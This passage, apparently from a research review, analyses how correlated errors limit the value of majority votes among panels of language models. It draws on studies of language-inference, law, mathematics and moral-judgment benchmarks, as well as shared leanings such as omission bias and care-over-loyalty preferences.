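A simulated job market avoids that problem because it uses only the models' rankings. In the simulation, 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If they ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any careful reader would reject, so the figure includes correct judgments the models share as well as shared errors.

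### What shared errors cost a nine-model panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how shared errors affect the result of a vote. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "The shop closed an hour ago" contradicts "The shop is open". The models classified 1,000 pairs from each of two collections, MNLI and SNLI. For 1,000 items from a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses was the better explanation. One hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label served as the answer key, which makes it closer than an exam key to the annotator majorities used in moral studies. The sample contained equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

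Each model's answer to each item was first marked right or wrong. On MNLI, the error correlation between two models averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. By Kish's formula, the nine models are then equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models are equivalent to 1.96 on average, and at this correlation adding more models could not raise the number above about 2.6.

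In the second step, the study calculated how accurate the majority would have been if the same models had erred independently. It estimated how often each model gave each label when a given label was correct, separately for three levels of human disagreement, and then simulated 10,000 independent votes on every item. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for the real majority. The table also includes RewardBench, a set of 1,000 questions about which of two chatbot replies is better.

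| Task | Options | Mean $\phi$ | Effective votes | Majority | Best model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2 | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2 | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The 22-point shortfall on MNLI would be smaller on a yes-or-no task. The nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, and nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority on about 87 percent of yes-or-no questions. The prediction for MNLI is higher because each question has two wrong labels, and independent wrong votes usually split between them.

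All nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent voters with a competence of 0.675 would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. The models voted unanimously on 319 items, and the unanimous label was correct 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when at least one model dissented. Unanimity is therefore informative, but the unanimous label was still wrong on 29 items. On the other 22 items that every model got wrong, the models split between the two wrong labels, so they would have been unanimous there too if there had been only two options.

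The errors also skewed toward wrongly labeling items as contradictions. This mistake accounted for 51 percent of the cases that all nine models got wrong, although only 16.5 percent of the items were contradictions. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone made the majority vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often erred together with Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6).

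Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 made little difference, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, effective votes fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. In Li and Hai's smaller check, reasoning made repeated samples of one model less alike, but different models may still make the same mistake after reasoning.

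### Difficulty and the human comparison

Errors would also correlate if some items were hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests this by measuring difficulty by disagreement among the 100 people. One check shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves any correlation due to difficulty measured this way and removes the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

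In a second check, allowing for difficulty in the prediction removed 6.8 percent of the 22-point shortfall with three levels of difficulty and 13.5 percent with ten. Across all the datasets, ten levels left 66 to 87 percent of the shortfall unexplained. The models also shared errors where people found the answer clear. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

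These checks rule out human uncertainty as the main cause, but they measure only how difficult an item is for people. A sentence pair that almost everyone reads correctly could contain a word that misleads every model. The error would then come from both the item and something the models share, and sorting items by human disagreement would not detect it. If moral errors follow the same pattern, panels of models will sometimes be unanimous and wrong on cases that most people find easy.

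By the same measure, groups of ten human labels were worth 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. These figures correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

For each item, the study drew ten human labels at random from the 100 available instead of following the same ten people across items. The human result therefore describes a randomly mixed group and could overstate the effective number of votes among ten colleagues or ten members of one congregation. Careless mistakes also raise the effective number of votes. An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes errors that nobody else shares, which lowers the correlation without improving the group's judgment. Part of the human advantage may be noise, though a majority vote removes this kind of noise best.

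### Similar errors from different companies

On MNLI, using models from different companies did little to reduce shared error. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies (Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek). The most accurate models tended to fail on the same hard items. A panel of seven, made up of the most accurate model from each family, had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven drawn from the same nine models.

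Li and Hai found similar overlap on their four approve-or-reject tasks. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the latent correlation between members of different families averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. For voters with a competence of 0.675, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.40, almost exactly the MNLI figure. After controlling for capability and task type, Li and Hai could not tell whether models from the same family were more alike than models from different families on the items that deserved rejection.

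Correlations vary widely between pairs of models. If every voter has a competence of 0.8, a majority vote of unlimited size would remove 79 percent of a single voter's errors at the low end of Li and Hai's range of correlations, but only 10 percent at the high end. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and excludes pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything. A well-chosen panel could therefore do much better than a typical one, but choosing it requires a record of which answers were wrong.

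### The best member and the average member

The nine-model panel barely matched its best member on MNLI, but it was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. Much of the disagreement about whether panels work comes from comparing them with the best member in some cases and the average member in others.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, and the least accurate, Command R, scored 57.7 percent. The majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, lower than each of the four best models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Models of similar capability gave more similar answers than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered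 more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. The majority did not beat Gemini, but it scored almost ten points above the average model's 74.6 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and they infer from this that the group has the knowledge but voting fails to extract it. That inference is weak, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

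All 15 models missed five of the questions, but not all of these misses are clear errors. One question depended on an official resolution that the models had not been given. Another asked when criminal law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues list as contested doctrine. The models may all have missed that question only because their answers matched a different side of the dispute from the answer key. Moral benchmarks could contain many disputed questions like this one.

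The most favourable result for panels on a classification task comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon. Seven models from different companies judged whether product descriptions supported particular claims about the products. A description that mentions a silver finish, for example, supports the claim that the product is silver, contradicts the claim that it is black, and leaves its weight unknown. The 12,726 descriptions were in four languages, and each model judged every description with three different prompts, which gave 21 votes per description.

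The majority was right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single combination of model and prompt and 88.0 percent for the average one. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, because the error correlation averaged 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 between votes from the same model with different prompts and 0.34 between votes from different models. Varying the model therefore helped more than varying the prompt, with an average accuracy of 91.8 percent for one vote from each of three models and 89.9 percent for three votes from one model.

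However, Scarinci and colleagues made their answer key in a way that favours the panel. An automatic process had produced each description and a label for it. In the 88.9 percent of cases where the panel's majority agreed with that label, the label became the official answer without human review, so the panel was right by definition. An expert later checked 400 of these cases and rejected the label in 12. After adjusting for the larger share of unanimous votes in the full set, this implies that the key and the panel are wrong together on about 2.1 percent of all descriptions.

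With those cases counted as errors, the panel's accuracy drops to about 93 percent. The best member's true score could be higher or lower than 92.1 percent, because the key would have marked it wrong when it correctly dissented from the panel and right when it shared the panel's error. If it dissented correctly in half of those cases, its score would stay at 92.1 percent and the panel would lead by about one point instead of three. If it dissented correctly in all of them, it would beat the panel. The panel probably beat its members, but by less than the published margin.

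A majority vote beats its best member when it outscores the average member by more than the best member does. The table gives both margins in percentage points.

| Panel | Average member | Majority | Best member | Gain from voting | Best member's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (MNLI) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Manrique and colleagues | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% | 9.7 | 15.9 |
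| Scarinci and colleagues | 88.0% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 7.2 | 4.1 |

The law panel gained the most from voting but still did worse than its best member, because its members differed so much in competence. When one model is far better than the others, the weaker ones can outvote it. The best judge of product descriptions had only a small lead, which was small enough for the panel to overcome.

The benefit of voting also depends on how competent the voters are. The nine-model panel and the product panel had similar error correlations, but voting removed about 14 percent of the average member's errors in the first and 60 percent in the second. The bell-curve model predicts such a difference. At a latent correlation of 0.6, a majority vote with an unlimited number of voters raises accuracy from 67.5 to 72 percent for one set of voters and from 88 to 93.5 percent for the other. These predictions assume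 two options and equally competent voters, so they may be close to the real results partly by luck.

Whether it is fairer to compare a panel with its best member or its average member depends on whether anyone could have identified the best member beforehand. In Colombian law, a few hundred questions with known answers were enough to show that Gemini was more accurate than each of the other 14 models. Nobody can run that test for moral accuracy, so a person who asks one model for a moral verdict doesn't know where it ranks and could as easily have picked a below-average model as an above-average one. The average member is therefore the more realistic comparison on moral questions, though a panel that improves on the average may still be far from reliable.

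### The number of possible wrong answers

Voting across models has done much better on mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared two ways of choosing among them, self-consistency and what Liu calls cross-model consensus. For cross-model consensus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, and Liu chose the Qwen solution that most of them supported.

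| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Cross-model consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% |

Consensus beat self-consistency on all five benchmarks, though the difference on GPQA could be due to chance. When the four models each answered without solutions to choose from, their vote scored 70.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3 percent for a vote over 32 samples from Qwen.

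In these comparisons, the panel benefits both from its members' differing errors and from including some models that are better than Qwen. A vote over DeepSeek's own samples scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024, so sampling a different model removes much of Qwen's deficit. Liu also ran a fairer test, in which the panel and the repeated samples had the same average accuracy. The panel then led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which is four or five problems out of 30. On GPQA and a second AIME exam, the difference ranged from 0.8 points in favour of repeated sampling to 3.6 points in favour of the panel. Combining different models does seem to provide a benefit that more samples from one model cannot, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

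Lower error correlation does not explain why Liu's panel did so well when others did not. The correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. Four voters with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. Errors were more correlated among Liu's models than among the nine models on MNLI, whose correlation was 0.391.

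The better explanation is that models' wrong answers to mathematics problems tend to differ, so two correct votes out of four may be enough to win. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 60 AIME problems, and did so on 0.4 percent of MATH-500 problems. This happened on 3.0 percent of GPQA questions and on 14.3 percent of MMLU-Pro questions, where the models chose from a fixed list of up to ten options. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time on MATH-500 but 70.2 percent on MMLU-Pro.

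Liu read all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimous and marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but formatted differently from the key. The other four came from a shared habit or assumption. In one, every model gave the energy change of a reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the key gave it per gram. Some of the low GPQA scores may also be due to formatting, since Liu describes grading by option letter but these answers were free text.

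A formula from the study separates the two conditions for a unanimous mistake. All $M$ models must be wrong, and their wrong answers must coincide. Let $s$ be the probability that a model's wrong answer is the one that other mistaken models also tend to give. If there is one such answer, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } M \text{ give the same wrong answer}) = s^{M} \times \Pr(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong}).$$

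Suppose that four models are all wrong on the same 10 percent of questions. If half of their wrong answers are the shared one, $s$ is 0.5 and all four models give the same wrong answer on 0.6 percent of questions. If the only possible verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", each question has only one wrong answer, so $s$ is 1 and all four give the same wrong answer on 10 percent of questions.

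## Studies of several models judging the same moral cases

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers have given the same cases to several models and to people, compared their verdicts, and looked for leanings that most of the models share.

### A mixed panel and the range of human opinion

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests whether models reproduce how people divide over a dilemma. The researchers collected posts and commenters' verdicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Much of this forum is in models' training data, so they might recall those verdicts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's vocabulary, then asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2 percent of posts whose retellings it never identified as coming from there, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776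 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma.

Ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers measured the gap between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60 percent of people approve and 85 percent of a model's answers do, the gap is 0.25. The researchers also built a panel by combining single answers from different models, and compared the full mix of answers, rather than a majority vote, with the human judgments.

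The panel had the smallest average gap, 0.22. The paper's main text gives 0.25 for the best single models, but an appendix table gives 0.23 for o1, so the panel's lead is small. At a temperature of zero, the panel and o1 tie at 0.29.

Mixing helped because the models' departures from human opinion partly cancelled. If 60 percent of people approve of an action, a model that approves 80 percent of the time and one that approves 40 percent of the time each have a gap of 0.2, but an equal mixture of the two has none. If they approve 80 and 90 percent of the time, both lean the same way, and the mixture's gap is the average of theirs. The ten models' gaps average 0.29 and the panel's gap is 0.22, so about a quarter of the average gap cancelled out. The rest remained because the models, taken together, leaned the same way.

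A majority vote would probably have done worse than the mixture on this measure. A vote gives one verdict per dilemma, so if 75 percent of people approve, even a verdict of approval leaves a gap of 0.25. The dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of human agreement from 50 to 100 percent, so a vote that matched the human majority every time would still have an average gap of about 0.25. The panel's success is therefore not evidence for majority voting.

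A small gap also does not mean that the verdicts are correct. Tossing a coin 32 times for each dilemma would give an average gap of about 0.26, close to that of the best single models. On the dilemmas where people are most evenly split, the coin's gap would fall to about 0.08, while the GPT models had a gap of 0.34 and the panel about 0.3. Even the models closest to human opinion often kept to a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable". A majority vote would make that leaning uniform.

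The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. A classifier identified the values in each explanation, and the researchers grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common, nine of which were the same, made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

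Some of this difference is unsurprising, since 32 answers from one model are more like one person answering 32 times than like 32 people. The difference looks smaller within a single dilemma, where the diversity of values, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people. The models are also old by now, as the newest, o3-mini, came out in early 2025.

### How often models depart from people together

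*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on a more controlled set of cases. It used 500 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, with 100 each from the parts on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Each item has two possible labels. In the deontology part, for example, someone answers a request with an excuse, which is labelled reasonable or unreasonable. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, and their majority label was the reference standard.

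Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that label on 88.9 percent of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7 percent and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3 percent. Pairs of these models agreed on 91.2 percent of items on average, slightly more than the 88.1 percent for pairs of annotators.

Machidon and colleagues do not calculate how far the models' errors overlap, but their figures allow a rough estimate, which is not theirs. Count every departure from the annotators' majority as an error. Suppose that each model departs with the same probability $e$ and that every pair of models has the same error correlation $\phi$. With only two labels, two models agree when both match the majority or both depart from it, which happens with probability

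$$A = 1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\phi).$$

The three models departed from the majority on 11.4 percent of items on average. If their errors were independent, two models would agree on about 80 percent of items. Pairs agreed on 91.2 percent, which implies a $\phi$ of about 0.56. By Kish's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Any two models would both depart from the majority on about 7 percent of items, compared with 1.3 percent if their errors were independent.

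The same figures imply that the three models split two to one on about 13 percent of items. A majority vote overrules one model on each of those items, so voting can change the average match with the annotators by at most 4.4 points. The match would rise from 88.6 to 93.0 percent if the outvoted model always disagreed with the annotators, and fall to 84.2 percent if it always agreed with them. All three models would agree with one another against the annotators' majority on between 13 and 35 of the 500 items.

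The assumption of equal error rates is nearly true here. The reference standard is the weaker part of the estimate because it rests on only three people. Their 88.1 percent agreement implies that they split two to one on about 18 percent of items, so one person's vote decided the reference label on those items. If a larger group of people would have reversed the majority on 20 of the 500 items, and all three models gave the larger group's verdict on those 20, counting these verdicts as right would lower $\phi$ to about 0.36 and raise the effective number of votes to about 1.8.

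A model can also disagree with the annotators' majority without making a moral error. In one item from the justice part, someone who has sold a customer a nice truck claims to deserve good publicity from him in return. All the annotators found this expectation reasonable, but all three leading models classified it as unreasonable. The annotators seem to have treated a good word as a fair return for a good truck, while the models' answers seem to reflect the view that the customer owed only the price. Either view is defensible. Because the models all gave the same answer, a vote among them would not have shown that anyone disagreed.

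All the annotators share a broadly Central European background, and Machidon and colleagues chose the items for their moral content instead of drawing them at random. The overlap could differ on the longer, messier problems that people bring to chatbots.

### Reasons the models share

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models for their reasons. In the commonsense part, respondents could choose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping, to explain why an action was wrong. The table shows how often two respondents gave the same reasons. For the principles, it shows overlap, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. The other two rows show simple agreement. The last column covers seven models: the three above and four smaller open ones.

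| Reason given | Two annotators | Two leading models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense morality (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, deontology (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why the expectation is or isn't fair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In every row, the three leading models share more reasons with one another than with people. But an annotator and a model overlap only a little less than two annotators do, so the models' reasons are not foreign to people. They are notable mainly for how narrowly they cluster.

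In one example, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at the toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the deontology items, the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time, while the annotators most often chose "irrelevant", at 38 percent. In the commonsense part, the models cited respect more often than the annotators did, and honesty and promise-keeping less often.

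A majority vote counts only labels and discards these reasons, although they bear on how much the agreement is worth. If three people call the sister's action unacceptable because she broke a confidence, acted behind her brother's back and upset her mother, a listener who rejects one of these arguments still has two to consider. But when three models all say that she was disrespectful, rejecting that argument leaves the listener with no others. The stated reasons are limited evidence of what the agreement is worth, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, a reservation Machidon and colleagues also make.

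### Care and fairness before loyalty

An error correlation shows that models disagree with people on the same cases, but not whether the models share a general leaning. The majority usually outvotes a leaning held by only a minority of the panel, but if most of the panel shares the leaning, voting makes it more uniform.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, looked for such leanings with 1,079 dilemmas. Each offered six actions, one for each value in a version of Moral Foundations Theory (authority, care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity). The researchers asked models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families to choose among six, three or two of the actions, or to accept or reject a single action. They varied the wording and the order of the options.

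When all six options were available, every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. The same pattern held in the other formats, except when Llama 3 70B and the GPT models judged a single action on its own. GPT-4o, for example, rarely picked the sanctity option from a list but accepted it comparatively often when it was the only option. Most members of a panel would therefore pass over the loyal action when asked which of six is best, but they might approve it when asked only whether it is acceptable.

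GPT-4o wrote the test's dilemmas and graded their quality, and it represented some values better than others. The researchers counted 1,068 scenarios that represent care but only 821 that represent loyalty and 803 that represent sanctity, so some of the models' preference for care may reflect better-written options. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but four of the five newer models that Wasson and colleagues tested also put physical care first and loyalty last in their averaged answers.

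Most models seem to share this leaning, and a panel vote would preserve it wherever care and loyalty conflict. The sister's case may be such a conflict, since telling the mother protects the mother's savings, while staying silent is loyal to the brother. A panel whose members all put care first will tend to approve of the sister, and adding more members with the same priorities does not change that.

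Jotautaitė and colleagues note that the leaning roughly matches the values of people in rich Western democracies and suspect that models absorb it from their training data. Someone who thinks those values are right will see the models' agreement as shared competence. A vote among the models cannot settle whether the leaning is a mistake, because the result would be the same in either case.

### Differences between cultures

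If the correct verdict depends on a society's own norms, a model has to know how norms differ between societies. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues compared five models with two international surveys about topics such as divorce, euthanasia and drinking alcohol. They scored each country's view of each topic from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). For each model, they compared the probability of a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with that of the same sentence using "never" instead of "always".

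In the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries and 19 topics, people's scores averaged −0.58, with a variance of 0.075. All five models were more permissive, with averages from 0.10 to 0.47, and their scores varied less, with variances from 0.004 to 0.021. Both differences also appeared in the other survey. The models also did not reproduce which topics divide countries most, as no model's variance by topic had a statistically significant correlation with the variance in either survey.

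All the models leaned the same way here, so a majority vote among them would have overstated how permissive people are in almost every country. But this is weak evidence about current panels, because the models were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with at most 774 million parameters, which is tiny even by 2024 standards. Some of them can barely be said to judge anything. The comparison of variances is also shaky, because differences in log probabilities and survey ratings are different kinds of quantities.

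Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, found more variety with somewhat larger models. They tested models in ten languages on 6,500 scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Preferences varied between models, and between languages within the same model. Almost all of the models, especially Llama 3, also differed greatly from people, for instance by preferring to save fewer people rather than more. A majority vote would not remove a preference that most of the models share.

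A model could answer differently in Korean and in German for reasons unrelated to what Koreans and Germans believe, so variation between languages does not show that it has learned the local norms. A panel's verdicts could differ between the two languages and still be wrong by local standards in both.

### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act, a tendency called omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether this bias is stronger in language models. They compared models with 285 people from a representative American sample on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen dilemmas set the consequences of an action against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest against the common good.

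The models usually endorsed inaction in the 13 moral dilemmas, and did so more often than people. In the other nine they were more altruistic than people, which many would count in their favour. A study with 474 new participants confirmed this omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* also reports that most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on how the question was worded. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

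The last study suggests why models from different companies might share these biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that its developer had further trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, nor did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. If chatbot training has the same effect at other companies, it is a common cause of the kind that jury theorists worry about. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the earlier studies used models now at least two years old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

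Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias in 13 models, some of them newer. They wrote two versions of each case, with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one case, a driver has hit a deer and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that judges only by the outcome will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction whatever the outcome.

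The table shows the models' answers to the benchmark's 218 pairs of questions, in percent.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
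| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

Ten of the 13 models chose inaction both times more often than action both times. Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did the reverse, even though GPT-4o was one of the models Cheung and colleagues had tested for omission bias. Only Gemma 3 12B chose inaction both times on more than half of the pairs. Most models thus share a mild leaning toward inaction. In each of the three families with two sizes, the leaning was weaker in the larger model.

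These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers about the outcome when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. For the eight models in their main test, the average rate of double inaction was 30 percent on the chosen scenarios and about 17 percent in a random sample of all their scenarios. The test also cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since inaction is always the "no" answer. Some philosophers would say that killing the deer and letting a friend kill it are morally different acts, in which case two "no" answers need not be inconsistent.

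### What a vote does with omission bias

If most of a panel's members answer "no" to both versions of the same case, the majority does too. Lee and colleagues report how often each model shows omission bias overall, but not how often the models show it on the same scenarios, so their figures do not show how common this would be. A majority can also show omission bias when hardly any of the panel's members do. If five models judge the deer case, for example, three could answer "no" to each version while only one answers "no" to both.

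| | Have the friend go ahead? | Stop the friend? |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that favour killing the deer | Yes | No |
| Two models that oppose it | No | Yes |
| One model with omission bias | No | No |
| Majority | No (3–2) | No (3–2) |

Four of the five models have a consistent view, but they are split two to two, so the biased model decides both votes. The panel votes to leave the deer to suffer in one version and to let the friend kill it in the other. If three models had favoured killing the deer in both versions, the majority would have too, even if the other two models were biased. Voting removes omission bias when the consistent models mostly agree, but it can make the panel's verdicts biased when those models are evenly divided.

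The instructions given to all members also affect their bias. When Lee and colleagues told models to think step by step before answering, all eight in the main test chose inaction both times less often, and the average rate fell from 30 to 14 percent of pairs. The average rate of choosing action both times rose from 6 to 14 percent, so some of the bias reversed instead of disappearing. Another prompt told the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then give a final answer. All eight became more biased, and five chose inaction both times on more than half of the pairs. With this prompt, most members of a panel of these models would have shared an omission bias that they did not share under the plain instructions.

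### Models that lean in different directions

Two models from the same company can tend toward different answers to the same dilemma. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on two classic cases, with 1,000 requests per model for each case. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a group of people to a single person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the group is to push a man into the trolley's path.

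| Case and model | Yes | No | No clear answer or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 40.5% |

For each model, a plurality of the yes-or-no answers would favour pulling the lever. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o's answers would favour not pushing the man, while o1-mini's would favour pushing him by two to one among the answers that took a side. A panel containing both models would have shown this disagreement, which repeated sampling of either one alone would have missed, but the panel's verdict would have depended on which other models were in it.

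Models can also all be biased, but in different ways. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or gender, in 50,400 trials. Every model showed significant biases, but the preferences differed with the type of model and the dilemma. Open-source models, for example, favoured marginalised groups more strongly. Mixing types of model in a panel would weaken such a preference, but a panel of only open-source models would keep it.

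*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from people in distinct ways. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people. If 60 percent of people favour one option and a model favours it nearly every time, the model matches the majority but does not reflect how divided people are, and taking a vote does not change that.

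Some of these leanings may come from the question format rather than the models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That is too sweeping for studies that randomised the order and varied the wording, as Jotautaitė and colleagues did. But the concern is fair for panels, because researchers usually give every member the same prompt. If most of the models favour whichever option comes first, the majority will too, and swapping the options will change what looks like a shared moral view.

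## Experiments on weighting, diversity and discussion

When most members of a panel lean the same way, the majority vote does too. Researchers have tried to improve on the plain majority by giving some members more weight, requiring more votes for approval, choosing the members differently, varying their instructions, or letting them discuss the question before voting. Any of these can help only by using information that a simple count leaves out, so it matters what that information is and where it comes from.

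### Weighting voters by estimated accuracy

More reliable voters should have more heavily weighted votes. For independent voters choosing between two equally likely answers, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. With these weights, one voter who is right 90 percent of the time counts for more than five voters combined who are each right 60 percent of the time. On moral questions, however, nobody has an answer key from which to calculate $a$.

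The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates accuracy from the votes alone. With the verdicts "acceptable" and "unacceptable", it works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each case as the provisional answer.
2. For each voter, estimate how often it votes "acceptable" when the provisional answer is "acceptable", and how often when it is "unacceptable".
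3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each case is acceptable. Voters with low estimated error rates now have more influence.
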